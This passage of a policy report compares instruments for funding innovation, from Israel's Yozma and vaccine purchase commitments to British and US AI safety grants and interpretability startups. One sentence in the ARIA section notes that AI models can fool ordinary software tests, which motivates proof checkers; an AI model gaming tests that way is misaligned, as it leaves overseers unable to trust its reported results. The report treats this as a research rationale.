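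Yozma is a single case with no comparison group. Venture capital was also growing quickly in other countries in the late 1990s, and Israel already had plenty of inventions to fund. The option would be worth little in fields where even successful companies earn modest profits, which may include much of AI safety research.

In 2024 Israel announced a new version of its Yozma fund to reduce its dependence on foreign investors, who had supplied 71 percent of the money for its high-tech startups since 2015. The state now adds 30 cents to each dollar that institutions such as pension funds put into Israeli venture funds. In the first four years an institution can buy out the state's share at 1 percent interest a year, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Institutional Program*. The authority's *Yozma Fund Deploys USD 450M to Strengthen Israeli Venture Capital Funds* (2026) reported that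 by January 2026 the scheme had commitments of about $365 million to 11 funds, including $79 million of public money. It is too early to say how much the institutions would have invested without the scheme.

### Canada paid savers in advance

Canada's labour-sponsored funds began in Quebec in the early 1980s and spread to most other provinces in the 1990s. Cumming and MacIntosh (2003), in *Comparative Venture Capital Governance*, describe how the funds worked. A trade union sponsored each fund and appointed most of its board but had no claim on the profits. Only individuals could invest, and they received tax credits on up to C$5,000. The usual credits were 15 percent from the province and 15 percent from the federal government, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper.

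A saver who put in C$5,000 got C$1,500 back at once. In most provinces the saver had to hold the shares for eight years to keep the credits. If the fund made no profit over those years, the saver still earned about 4.6 percent a year on the C$3,500 spent. The fund could lose 30 percent of its money before the saver lost anything. Savers therefore had little reason to check whether the managers were any good, and the funds grew large despite poor returns.

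The law made matters worse by requiring funds to invest between 50 and 80 percent of new money in eligible businesses within a year or two. Managers who could not find enough good companies had to choose between poor investments and penalties. By the end of 1996, the funds' uninvested cash equalled three years of venture investment. Canada's second-largest labour-sponsored fund stopped raising money that year, when it had invested only 19 percent of its capital in eligible businesses.

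*Crowding out private equity* (Cumming and MacIntosh, 2006) concludes from data for 1977 to 2001 that Canada's tax-credit funds displaced so much private money that the country's total supply of venture capital shrank. A subsidised dollar can displace more than one private dollar. If subsidised funds bid up the price of startup shares, a pension fund's expected return may fall below what it can earn elsewhere. The pension fund may then withdraw its whole commitment, even if the subsidised funds would have taken only some of its deals.

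The evidence comes from one country during a period when much else changed, although Cumming and MacIntosh controlled for interest rates, economic growth and the stock market. In *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008) also found signs of crowding out in Canada but called them only suggestive. The credits cost the public about $300 million in 2006.

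### Why the results differed

Israel's subsidy became valuable only if a fund did well, whereas Canada paid savers before anyone had chosen a company to invest in. This is probably the most important difference, because it determined whether investors cared who managed the funds. Israel also required an experienced foreign partner, while Canada gave control to unions that did not share in the gains.

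The state of the market mattered too. Yozma spent a limited sum in a country with little venture capital to displace, and the government then sold its stakes. Canada's tax credits continued for years alongside an established private industry, and the funds had no date by which managers had to return the money. Two cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most. But Brander and colleagues found that companies relying mainly on public money did worst when private capital was plentiful. This fits the Canadian experience and is a reason for caution about general AI funds during the present boom.

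### Public funds in the AI boom

European governments now mostly invest through private funds, as Yozma did. Public venture commitments in Europe grew sixfold between 2007 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs*. A facility that the European Investment Fund runs with German public money had €4.6 billion by 2023. The main venture programmes of the British Business Bank, the UK's public development bank, also invest through private funds. But Bpifrance makes 45 percent of its investments directly in companies. Its €1.75 billion fund for larger startups supported 11 of the 31 French technology companies valued at more than $1 billion in 2022, though private investors may have been willing to back many of those 11 without it.

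The US government is a smaller venture investor. It took part in 8.1 percent of venture deals in 2023, up from 4.8 percent in 2022. Much of its support goes through Small Business Investment Companies, which are privately owned, federally regulated funds that provide loans as well as equity. There were 318 of these in September 2024, with $25 billion in capital.

Public funds in these countries almost always invest alongside private ones and have to earn a return. The OECD found that they therefore tend to invest in the industries that private investors already prefer. With so much venture capital now going to AI, a public fund with no AI policy could easily invest in many AI companies. AI would probably make up a smaller share of the fund's investments than of the whole venture market, because a few very large deals account for much of the AI total.

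Andonov and colleagues found that, before the AI boom, public institutions in rich countries were about 2 percentage points less likely than conventional investors to back companies in AI, robotics, chips and similar fields. These institutions were also less likely to back companies at the earliest stages, when private investors should learn the most from an official endorsement.

Governments have begun using these funds to favour particular fields, such as defence, green technology and "deep tech", meaning companies built on new science or engineering. A matching rule limits how far they can do this. A public fund for verifying AI claims, for example, might attract no private partners and so be unable to spend its money. A matching rule may limit the new US small-business awards in the same way.

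Israel's 2024 package is one way around the problem. The government worried that investors were neglecting deep tech in favour of software, but it still lets private managers choose the companies that the new Yozma backs. A separate programme gives startups direct grants for up to 60 percent of their first round, 50 percent of their seed round and 30 percent of their Series A. Startups must raise the rest privately, but they need much less private money at the start.

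The table sets these funds beside the Chinese model.

| Model | Who chooses the companies | Who bears the losses | Evidence on private follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidance funds | Officials, or the managers of sub-funds | The government and other shareholders, many of them state-owned | 53% of AI companies that took state money first later raised private money, more often after direct investment |
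| Israel's first Yozma programme | Private fund managers | The state and private partners, in proportion to their shares | Partners bought out most of the state's stakes, but there is no comparison group |
| Canada's labour-sponsored funds | Managers working for union-controlled boards | Taxpayers first, then savers | Total venture capital appears to have shrunk |
| Bpifrance | Its own staff for 45% of investments, private managers for the rest | The French state and its co-investors | Many prominent successes, but no comparison group |
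| Public development institutions worldwide | Mostly private managers | The institutions and the funds' other limited partners | Less conventional money in later rounds, except after direct investment |

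## Promises to buy: vaccines, carbon removal and facial recognition

A government can promise to buy a product without a private partner, which most public venture funds need. It has to describe the product, set money aside and convince companies that it will pay. The best-documented case is a promise to buy a vaccine, and a group of private companies later copied the idea for carbon removal. For AI, the best evidence comes from ordinary purchases by the Chinese police.

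### How an advance market commitment works

Suppose a company spends $400 million on a vaccine factory that can make 50 million doses a year for ten years, and each dose costs another $3.20 to make. Once the factory is running, a health agency could offer $3.25 a dose. The company would accept rather than leave the factory idle, but it would earn back only $25 million of the $400 million. A company that foresees this will not build the factory. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, call this the hold-up problem. An advance market commitment addresses it by fixing the terms before the company invests.

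Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed commitments to buy vaccines in 2004 for diseases like malaria, which mainly affect countries that cannot pay much for a vaccine. Donors launched the first in 2009, for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, describes the procedure in *How it works*.

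1. The World Health Organization wrote a specification that covered the vaccine's effectiveness, safety, dosing schedule and packaging.
2. Donors pledged $1.5 billion. The World Bank held their payments and passed them to Gavi under agreed terms.
3. Companies offered to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years. Each company's share of the target gave it the same share of the fund, so an offer of 50 million doses a year was worth $375 million.
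4. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the specification.
5. For roughly the first fifth of its doses, a company received $7 each, made up of an ordinary price of $3.50 and a top-up of $3.50 from the fund. It had to sell the rest for $3.50 or less.

In the example, sales at $3.50 would earn the company $150 million over ten years, leaving it with a loss of $250 million after the cost of the factory. The $375 million top-up turns that loss into a profit of $125 million. The company would still make a $50 million profit if countries ordered only half the planned doses, because the top-up is paid on the early doses.

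Tying the money to a supply commitment matters when there are few suppliers. Kremer and colleagues show that if donors paid a bonus on each dose without requiring this commitment, a lone supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

Countries also paid about 20 cents a dose. This charge protects donors from paying for a product that meets the specification but nobody wants. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes. The pneumococcal scheme weakened this protection slightly, because Gavi guaranteed to buy part of the forecast amount even if countries did not order it.

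### What the vaccine commitment achieved

Pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged the money in 2007. The drug companies GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, and increased their commitments as Gavi asked for more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and annual supply had passed 160 million doses. Nearly half of the children in the eligible countries received the full course in 2018, a higher share than in the rest of the world.

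Gavi's price for the pneumonia vaccine fell from $3.50 to $2.90 by early 2020, while lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more. The Serum Institute of India then joined as a supplier at $2, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). Kremer and colleagues think the donors helped attract the institute by reserving part of the fund for later entrants, though the institute had also received substantial direct research funding.

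Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, it cost about $83 for each year of healthy life gained. They stress that this shows the vaccine's value but does not prove the commitment's, because nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

The pneumococcal vaccine, which Gavi bought under an advance commitment, is best compared with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Pneumococcal coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. If coverage had caught up at the rotavirus vaccine's rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But this compares only two vaccines, which also differed in other ways. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* lists other programmes that helped,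 and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization that came before the commitment.

### Was the vaccine already finished?

Critics argued that the donors had chosen the wrong target. According to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price. That vaccine did not cover all the strains common in developing countries, but GSK and Pfizer already had broader ones in late-stage trials. The two companies received 82 percent of the fund.

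A co-chair of the working group that had developed the proposal answered this criticism in Center for Global Development's *Dispute over Pneumococcal Vaccine Initiative* (2009). The co-chair agreed that the research was "largely done" and said the donors therefore aimed to expand production instead. Without the commitment, companies might have built enough capacity for richer countries and sold poorer ones whatever was left over.

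This reply justifies paying for a nearly finished vaccine, but one of the scheme's official goals was to speed up research. Gavi's final evaluation, which drew on interviews with 71 experts, found no evidence that the commitment had sped up new vaccine development. It also found that supply had grown because manufacturers became more confident about demand, and that the scheme had encouraged cheaper packaging in multi-dose vials.

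Supply still fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, according to MSF, delaying the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF blames forecasts that were too low, whereas the final evaluation found that forecasts tended to be too high, which reduced manufacturers' confidence, though both could be true of different years.

The two sides also disagree about the price. MSF thinks companies might have accepted less than $3.50, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one probably would have. But they argue that a low offer was risky, because many people would have died if companies had refused it. If the donors could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for about $1,600, a price of $2 would have made sense only if the chance of refusal was below 1.5 percent. At $150 per year of healthy life, the acceptable chance of refusal would have been about 25 percent.

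Donors may often choose products that are nearly ready, because companies close to market have more reason to lobby and politicians want results before they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for quick results and some for distant goals. Commitments for distant goals need a different design, because a developer must recover the cost of research as well as the cost of the factory. Reserving money for later entrants then becomes a bigger drawback, since it leaves less for whoever succeeds first.

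The pneumococcal case is good evidence that a promise to buy can change where large companies build capacity. It provides little evidence about venture capital, because GSK and Pfizer, unlike a startup, did not need outside investors to build a factory.

### Frontier's promise to buy carbon removal

Frontier, a promise to buy carbon removal, is closer to a test with startups, although its buyers are companies rather than governments. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere and storing it, for example by spreading farmland with crushed rock that absorbs it. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier in 2022 with $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026 a group that included Google, Salesforce and Anthropic added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion.

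Frontier borrowed the idea from the vaccine scheme but set no single price or method, because nobody knew which methods would work. It chooses suppliers with help from more than 60 technical reviewers and signs a separate contract with each. Frontier pays between $250,000 and $1.5 million in advance to companies testing new technologies. More mature companies can get contracts worth $10 million to $50 million, under which Frontier's buyers pay only when the company delivers. In August 2025, after a successful pilot, Frontier (2025) announced a $31.3 million contract with Planetary, which adds alkaline minerals to seawater. The advance payments work much like the small grants Howell studied, and only the larger contracts resemble an advance market commitment.

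By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1.84 million tonnes of carbon removal, or about $370 a tonne, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5 percent of the total, and more than two thirds of those deliveries had come since November 2025. Frontier warns that some of the rest may arrive late or never. Under the larger contracts, a supplier's investors bear the loss if it fails, and the buyers lose nothing.

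The number of carbon-removal companies has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). More than 350 other corporate buyers have entered the market. Frontier may have drawn many of these companies and their investors into the field. But several governments also passed laws that create demand for carbon removal, and some of the companies would have started anyway.

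The announcement counts companies rather than investment rounds, so it does not show whether suppliers raised venture money after signing. Bush (2026), in a trade newsletter, describes venture funding for carbon removal as uneven and the field as heavily dependent on a few buyers. Frontier has reviewed more than 500 companies, so a researcher with its records could compare the venture money later raised by applicants that were narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, as Howell did with energy grants. For the larger contracts, this comparison would not separate the effect of guaranteed sales from the effect of approval by expert reviewers.

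Frontier's plans for the new money show the limits of a private promise to buy. It intends to make about 10 to 15 large commitments lasting eight to ten years, and to favour places where government policy is likely to pay for carbon removal afterwards. It estimates that carbon removal on the scale it hopes for would need hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases a year by 2050. Investors in a large plant have to consider who will buy its output once Frontier's contracts end.

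### Chinese police contracts and facial recognition

Chinese governments buy about $5.6 billion worth of AI a year, according to the economists who traced the country's guidance funds. These purchases are ordinary contracts, not advance market commitments, but they show how having the state as a customer affects AI companies. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies companies that sell facial recognition to police and other security agencies. These contracts can give companies data as well as money. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces. Companies need such images to train their software and would struggle to collect as many privately.

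Beraja and colleagues separated the effect of the data from the effect of having a police contract at all. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of the companies whose first contract came from a security agency, 387 had "data-rich" contracts, meaning that the agency's area had more high-resolution street cameras per person than the median. The other 532 had "data-scarce" contracts, from agencies in areas with fewer cameras.

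Companies must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so Beraja and colleagues could count each company's products. They trained a neural network to sort the products by customer, such as a traffic system for a city or a recognition system for shops. In simplified form, their calculation is

Y = β(A × D) + δA + F + T + e

where Y is the number of commercial products a company has released so far, A is 1 after its first police contract, D is 1 if that contract was data-rich, F is a constant for each company, T is a constant for each half-year, and e is everything else. The term δ captures what happens after any police contract, and β captures the extra effect of a data-rich one. The published version estimates both separately for each half-year before and after the contract.

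Three years later, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than they would have with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20 percent over their level before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 52 percent. Before the contracts, the two groups had been developing at the same rate. Companies with data-scarce contracts also released more commercial software, so police work does not seem to have crowded it out. But police forces choose their suppliers, so the evidence that the contracts caused this general increase is weaker than the evidence for the effect of data.

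Data-rich contracts might also have helped companies by bringing more money, richer customers or better political connections. But the results barely changed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for the contract's value and the wealth of the area, or left out Beijing and Shanghai. They also tested whether the contracts helped by signaling quality, using companies whose parent group had already won a government contract through another subsidiary and was presumably known to customers and investors. Data-rich contracts still helped these companies, which suggests that the data itself mattered.

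This test compares one kind of police contract with another, so it does not rule out that police contracts in general reassure investors. The study also does not measure later venture investment. Cameras per person is only a proxy for the data a company received, and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly in about 72 percent of test cases. Product counts are a weak measure of quality, although companies with more products tended to have higher market values.

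### What the police contracts shaped

State contracts changed the kind of software companies made as well as the amount. After a data-rich contract, government products grew much faster than commercial ones, so companies shifted towards what the police wanted. Some of the commercial software also resembled police software. Beraja and colleagues explain that a company can adapt an algorithm that follows people across street cameras into one that follows shoppers through a store.

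Police demand also had a political cause. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local governments bought more facial recognition and more cameras in the quarter after protests and other unrest. They found similar results when they used changes in the weather to test whether unrest was the cause, since weather affects the likelihood of protests but has little to do with technology budgets.

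The purchases seem to have worked as intended. Weather that usually leads to unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest in places with one standard deviation more police AI. Two years after a first contract from a police agency in an area with recent unrest, companies had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. They were also three times as likely to begin exporting. Companies without contracts did not appear to lose out, so the purchases probably raised the industry's total output.

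This is the most direct evidence available on whether public purchases can steer AI. The contracts helped a commercial industry grow, but they also strengthened political control. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman add that giving data to selected companies may discourage new competitors.

### A product that can be tested and a buyer who is believed

| Buyer | How suppliers knew what to deliver | Why suppliers could trust the buyer | What followed |
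|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine donors | A written specification and an independent committee | Binding terms, with the World Bank holding the money | More production, and faster coverage than for the rotavirus vaccine |
| Frontier | A price for each tonne of carbon dioxide removed | Signed contracts, some with payment in advance | Hundreds of new companies, but no comparison group |
| Chinese police | Contracts with stated requirements, such as the number of faces a system must handle | Regular purchases over several years | About 1.9 more commercial products per company in three years after data-rich contracts than after data-scarce ones |

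All three buyers could say what they wanted and check whether they had received it. This took work for carbon removal, because in 2022 there were no outside registries or agreed methods for measuring permanent removal. Both now exist, and suppliers can have their tonnes verified. A commitment to buy AI safety tools would need a comparable test that a useless tool could not pass.

Companies also had to trust the buyer beyond the first contract. Vaccine makers grew less confident when Gavi's forecasts proved too high, even though its money was safe. Frontier now looks for governments that will keep buying after it stops. These cases cannot show that a testable product and a trusted buyer are enough, or that both are always necessary, because none of the buyers clearly lacked either. The vaccine donors were also buying a product that was nearly finished, and the Chinese police had data that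 companies could not easily get elsewhere. A government with neither advantage would probably have to offer more money for the same response.

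## Public programmes for AI safety research, by country

Governments support AI safety research mainly through grants, and some ask companies and foundations to share the cost. British programmes have tried several versions of this since 2024. One dropped part of its plan because private AI companies had moved faster than its managers expected.

### A British plan for provably safe AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. ARIA wanted to let people use powerful AI for jobs such as balancing an electricity grid, where a mistake could be disastrous. An AI system would propose a plan for running the grid, and a "gatekeeper" would allow the plan only if it came with a proof that it met a safety specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. A small program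 could check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. It planned a single £18 million grant for the machine learning, on terms published in its *Safeguarded AI* (2025). For-profit companies could not apply, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, but an AI developer could set up a separate non-profit to do the work. Applicants also had to show that outside funders would add at least £3.6 million, a fifth of the grant, if they won.

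ARIA stopped the competition around the time applications closed. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The abilities he had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default", and he thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. His successor, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026 that moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Ammann also thought that governments had become less likely to agree on requiring gatekeepers, so the programme now aims to make society's computer systems harder to attack.

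By moving the money, ARIA probably avoided funding something that private companies were about to build anyway. Few public funders could have done this so quickly. But the outside funders' promises depended on the grant and lapsed with it, and ARIA had already paid up to five teams for months of work on proposals. Investors deciding whether to follow a public programme want assurance that it will last, and they have less of it when a programme changes course within a year.

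The tools may still influence private research. ARIA will release them openly, and Dalrymple expected AI companies to use them in training, because a proof checker is harder for a model to fool than ordinary software tests. If they do, public money would influence the companies' research without any new venture investment, and a study that counted only funding rounds would miss the effect.

### Paying for proofs of security software

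Computer-checked proofs have long been too expensive for most software. The best-known example, a small operating-system core called seL4, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify, which would cost £2.7 million at £100,000 per engineer per year. In May 2026 ARIA offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team to build and verify security software with the help of AI (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). It expected each team to have two to four people and work for 10 to 15 months, or about two to five person-years. A team would therefore have to work at least five times as fast as the seL4 engineers to verify something of the same size.

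ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. The call remains open to startups, universities and non-profits. An earlier £14.2 million call for tools had similar terms, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA would pay up to the full cost, and it welcomed outside funding but did not require it.

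Several features of the cybersecurity call could help a startup raise money later. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and in the seventh week an independent red team attacks what they have built and reports the result. Investors can then read evidence about the product rather than rely on a panel's opinion of the applicant, and according to the prototyping account, they want such evidence. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs but own the software, so customers can check the security claim and still have to pay for the product. ARIA also offers introductions to investors. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its software within a year of finishing, ARIA may give someone else the right to do so or require the team to release it openly.

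These grants are far larger than the US first-phase awards that Howell studied and closer in size to the larger European ones. Eight projects are too few for a study like Howell's, and some of the teams may not be companies. Startups have taken part before, including HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. But universities led 16 of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists, and only one of the other six leaders was clearly at a company.

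ARIA's research also began with a way to restrain powerful AI, which had few obvious buyers, but ARIA now pays mostly for tools and for the use of AI to secure software, which many companies need. Private investors may find the new subject easier to fund, but it needs their money less because many of them were already backing AI security. Some possible targets remain close to AI safety, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft or tampering.

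### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. The three projects it described came from a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives, and Stanford researchers trying to make training more predictable.

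The partners include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic organisations such as Schmidt Sciences, and the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added in February. The announcements do not give the other partners' shares, so outsiders cannot calculate how much private money each public pound attracted.

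UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists venture capital among its benefits, meaning that private funders may invest in commercial alignment work. The coalition includes investors such as Sympatico Ventures. This is an unusually direct link between a public panel's choice and a venture fund, but few of the projects seem likely to lead to a company soon, because they cover subjects such as learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The 41 shortlisted proposals that did not win could serve as a comparison group for measuring the awards' effect. Later research funding would be a better outcome to compare than venture investment.

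The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised a second round for summer 2026 when it announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who planned around the second round have had to look for other funding, and any startup waiting for it would have had to do the same.

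### More British money, some of it in credits

The UK government announced a package of about £600 million ($800 million) in October 2026, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The AI Security Institute will receive £120 million of this for testing AI systems, research and technical standards, which is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Another £165 million will go to defending against biological threats, including £100 million for a new laboratory.

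OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million between them in credits for using their models, other computing, access and technical help, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The full amount would exceed the public funding, but credits cannot pay a scientist's salary. They also cost the donor less than their stated value if the price of using a model includes a profit. If £100 of credits costs a company £40 to supply, a £100 million gift costs it £40 million. A laboratory that builds its methods around one company's models may later become a paying customer.

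The government also wants to be an early customer for AI companies whose technology has moved beyond early research. Its announcement, *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, includes a challenge on testing the security and resilience of AI agents. As with Israel's Yozma, the aim is partly to help companies past a stage where private money is scarce, but a first contract also shows investors that somebody will pay for the product. The contract's effect on investors will depend on whether they expect other organisations to buy the same product.

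Two smaller British programmes involve private partners to different degrees. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers researchers up to £200,000 each from a £5 million budget, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Sims reported in *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research* that the laboratory began with £8.22 million of public money and an invitation to industry to add more. This invitation is much weaker than the condition ARIA set for its cancelled grant, because the government pays whether or not industry contributes.

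### The United States

The US government paid for research on understanding AI models well before the present boom. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Explainable AI, which funded 11 teams, mostly at universities, to build systems that could explain their decisions to users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which flagged video to examine. The teams tested whether the explanations improved people's decisions. The programme's managers later reported that people generally preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough, and could hinder people who had to work to interpret them.

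Many of the explanation methods of that period highlighted the parts of an image or text that seemed to influence a model. In 2018 researchers at Google showed that some of these highlights barely changed when they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, so those highlights could not have explained what the model had learned. Much of the field has since turned to studying models' internal workings directly. DARPA also helped fund such work at MIT, where David Bau studied what individual units inside a neural network respond to. Bau later moved to Northeastern University, where he leads a project that lets outside researchers examine the insides of large models. The National Science Foundation awarded the project $9 million in 2024.

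This resembles the way the BRAIN Initiative trained people who later worked in the field, but one researcher's career cannot show what the programme caused. It is also unclear whether private investors followed DARPA. Startups selling explanation tools appeared during the programme, but US lenders already had to give reasons for refusing credit, so banks had a reason to buy such tools regardless of DARPA.

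In 2023 the National Science Foundation started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that included money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and its partner Good Ventures. The first awards, announced that autumn, totalled $10.9 million. The foundations could have funded the same researchers themselves, but working with the agency gave them access to its reviewers and to university scientists who might never have applied to a foundation concerned with AI risk.

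In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a new programme on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and protecting them from attack. DARPA would lead it, working with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The plan set no budget, so investors could learn which subjects officials favoured but not whether they would pay for the work.

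### The European Union, Canada and Asia

The European Commission buys some of its safety research. In 2025 it sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on the risks of general-purpose AI models, such as whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Companies could bid, although a contract of this size would interest a consultancy more than a venture fund.

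Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute in 2024. Some of the research funding goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity, and both organisations also support the British Alignment Project. Sharing costs between governments can increase a small field's budget, but it does not bring in private money.

Singapore committed S$50 million in 2022 to a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which became the country's AI safety institute two years later. Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology, and the institute has published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. China's main science foundation funds a research plan on explainable and general methods for the next generation of AI. The plan is partly meant to build better AI,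 so a Chinese interpretability grant may be a sign to investors that officials want more capable models as much as safer ones.

| Programme | Sum | Instrument | Direction | Open to companies? | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Safeguarded AI, machine learning (cancelled) | £18 million | One grant | AI that can work under mathematical safety guarantees | Only through a separate non-profit | At least £3.6 million required |
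| UK, Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | £22 million | Grants to eight projects | Software with computer-checked proofs | Yes | Not a condition of applying |
| UK, Alignment Project | £27 million, including partners' money | Grants of up to £1 million | Alignment | Private investment on offer for commercial work | £5.6 million from OpenAI, plus undisclosed sums |
| US, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, including partners' money | Grants | Safety of systems that learn | Universities and non-profits only | Two philanthropic partners |
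| EU, AI safety contracts | About €9 million | Purchase of research | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Yes, as contractors | None |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Government institute, partly through grants | AI safety in general | Mostly academic researchers | None in this sum |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | University centre | Trustworthy technology, including AI | As research partners | None in this sum |

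The sums are not strictly comparable, because some cover one competition and others cover an institute for several years.

### Why a co-funder is not a venture investor

A venture fund investing £450,000, the average Alignment Project grant, in a company would want a chance of getting back about £12 million, based on the 27-fold return in the earlier example. A foundation that gives the same sum to a mathematician wants a useful result and expects no money back. An AI developer such as OpenAI falls between the two, because it could gain from a better training method even if nobody ever sold it. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, described its gift as complementing the company's own alignment work.

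Co-funding can therefore support alignment theory, which venture capital almost certainly cannot. But a gift is spent once, whereas a successful venture-backed company gives its investors more money to invest and leads other funds to look for similar companies. The amount of co-funding also depends on a few donors' budgets. The Alignment Project's total of about $36 million is less than private investors put into AI in an average hour of 2025.

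AI developers have a stake in the results, and may prefer research that improves their products to research that shows those products are unsafe or lets regulators check the developers' claims. The Alignment Project reduces this problem by having outside experts and a moderation board assess proposals. But if OpenAI left, a future round of the same size would lose about a fifth of its money, and the institute's officials know this when they decide what to fund next.

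It is also hard to tell whether a co-funder's money is new. Suppose a developer has £10 million a year for outside safety research and moves £5.6 million of it from its own grants to a public programme. The programme can report £5.6 million of private money, but researchers have no more than before. The gift may still change the direction of the research, because a public panel now chooses the projects. The same problem applies, perhaps more strongly, to foundations in this field, since they already fund much of the same work.

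Co-funders usually commit money before the panel has chosen any grant winners, so they cannot be responding to an award or a prototype. OpenAI joined seven months after the Alignment Project began, when the institute already had other developers as partners, and may have been responding to them or to the government. Venture investment in a grant winner comes later and depends on what that company has achieved. Adding co-funding to venture investment would make a programme look good at attracting investors even if no investor had looked at its results.

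## Private investment in interpretability, verification and AI security companies

Unlike the partners in the Alignment Project, venture investors expect their money back, but they have still put large sums into companies that study AI models, prove software correct or attack AI systems to find weaknesses. In the rounds described here, interpretability companies raised $225 million and formal verification companies more than $300 million, while the two companies that verify AI claims raised $33 million between them.

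### Interpretability

Most of the private investment in interpretability went to Goodfire, a San Francisco company. In April 2025, less than a year after Goodfire's founding, Menlo Ventures led its $50 million Series A round, and the AI developer Anthropic also invested, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 B Capital led a $150 million round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. The investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Juniper Ventures, which specialises in AI safety, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Another interpretability company, Resect AI, raised $25 million.

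Goodfire's software lets customers look inside a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. The company says it used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucination rate. Goodfire also examined a model the startup Prima Mente built to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments. The model relied mainly on the fragments' length, which scientists had not known to be useful for diagnosis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

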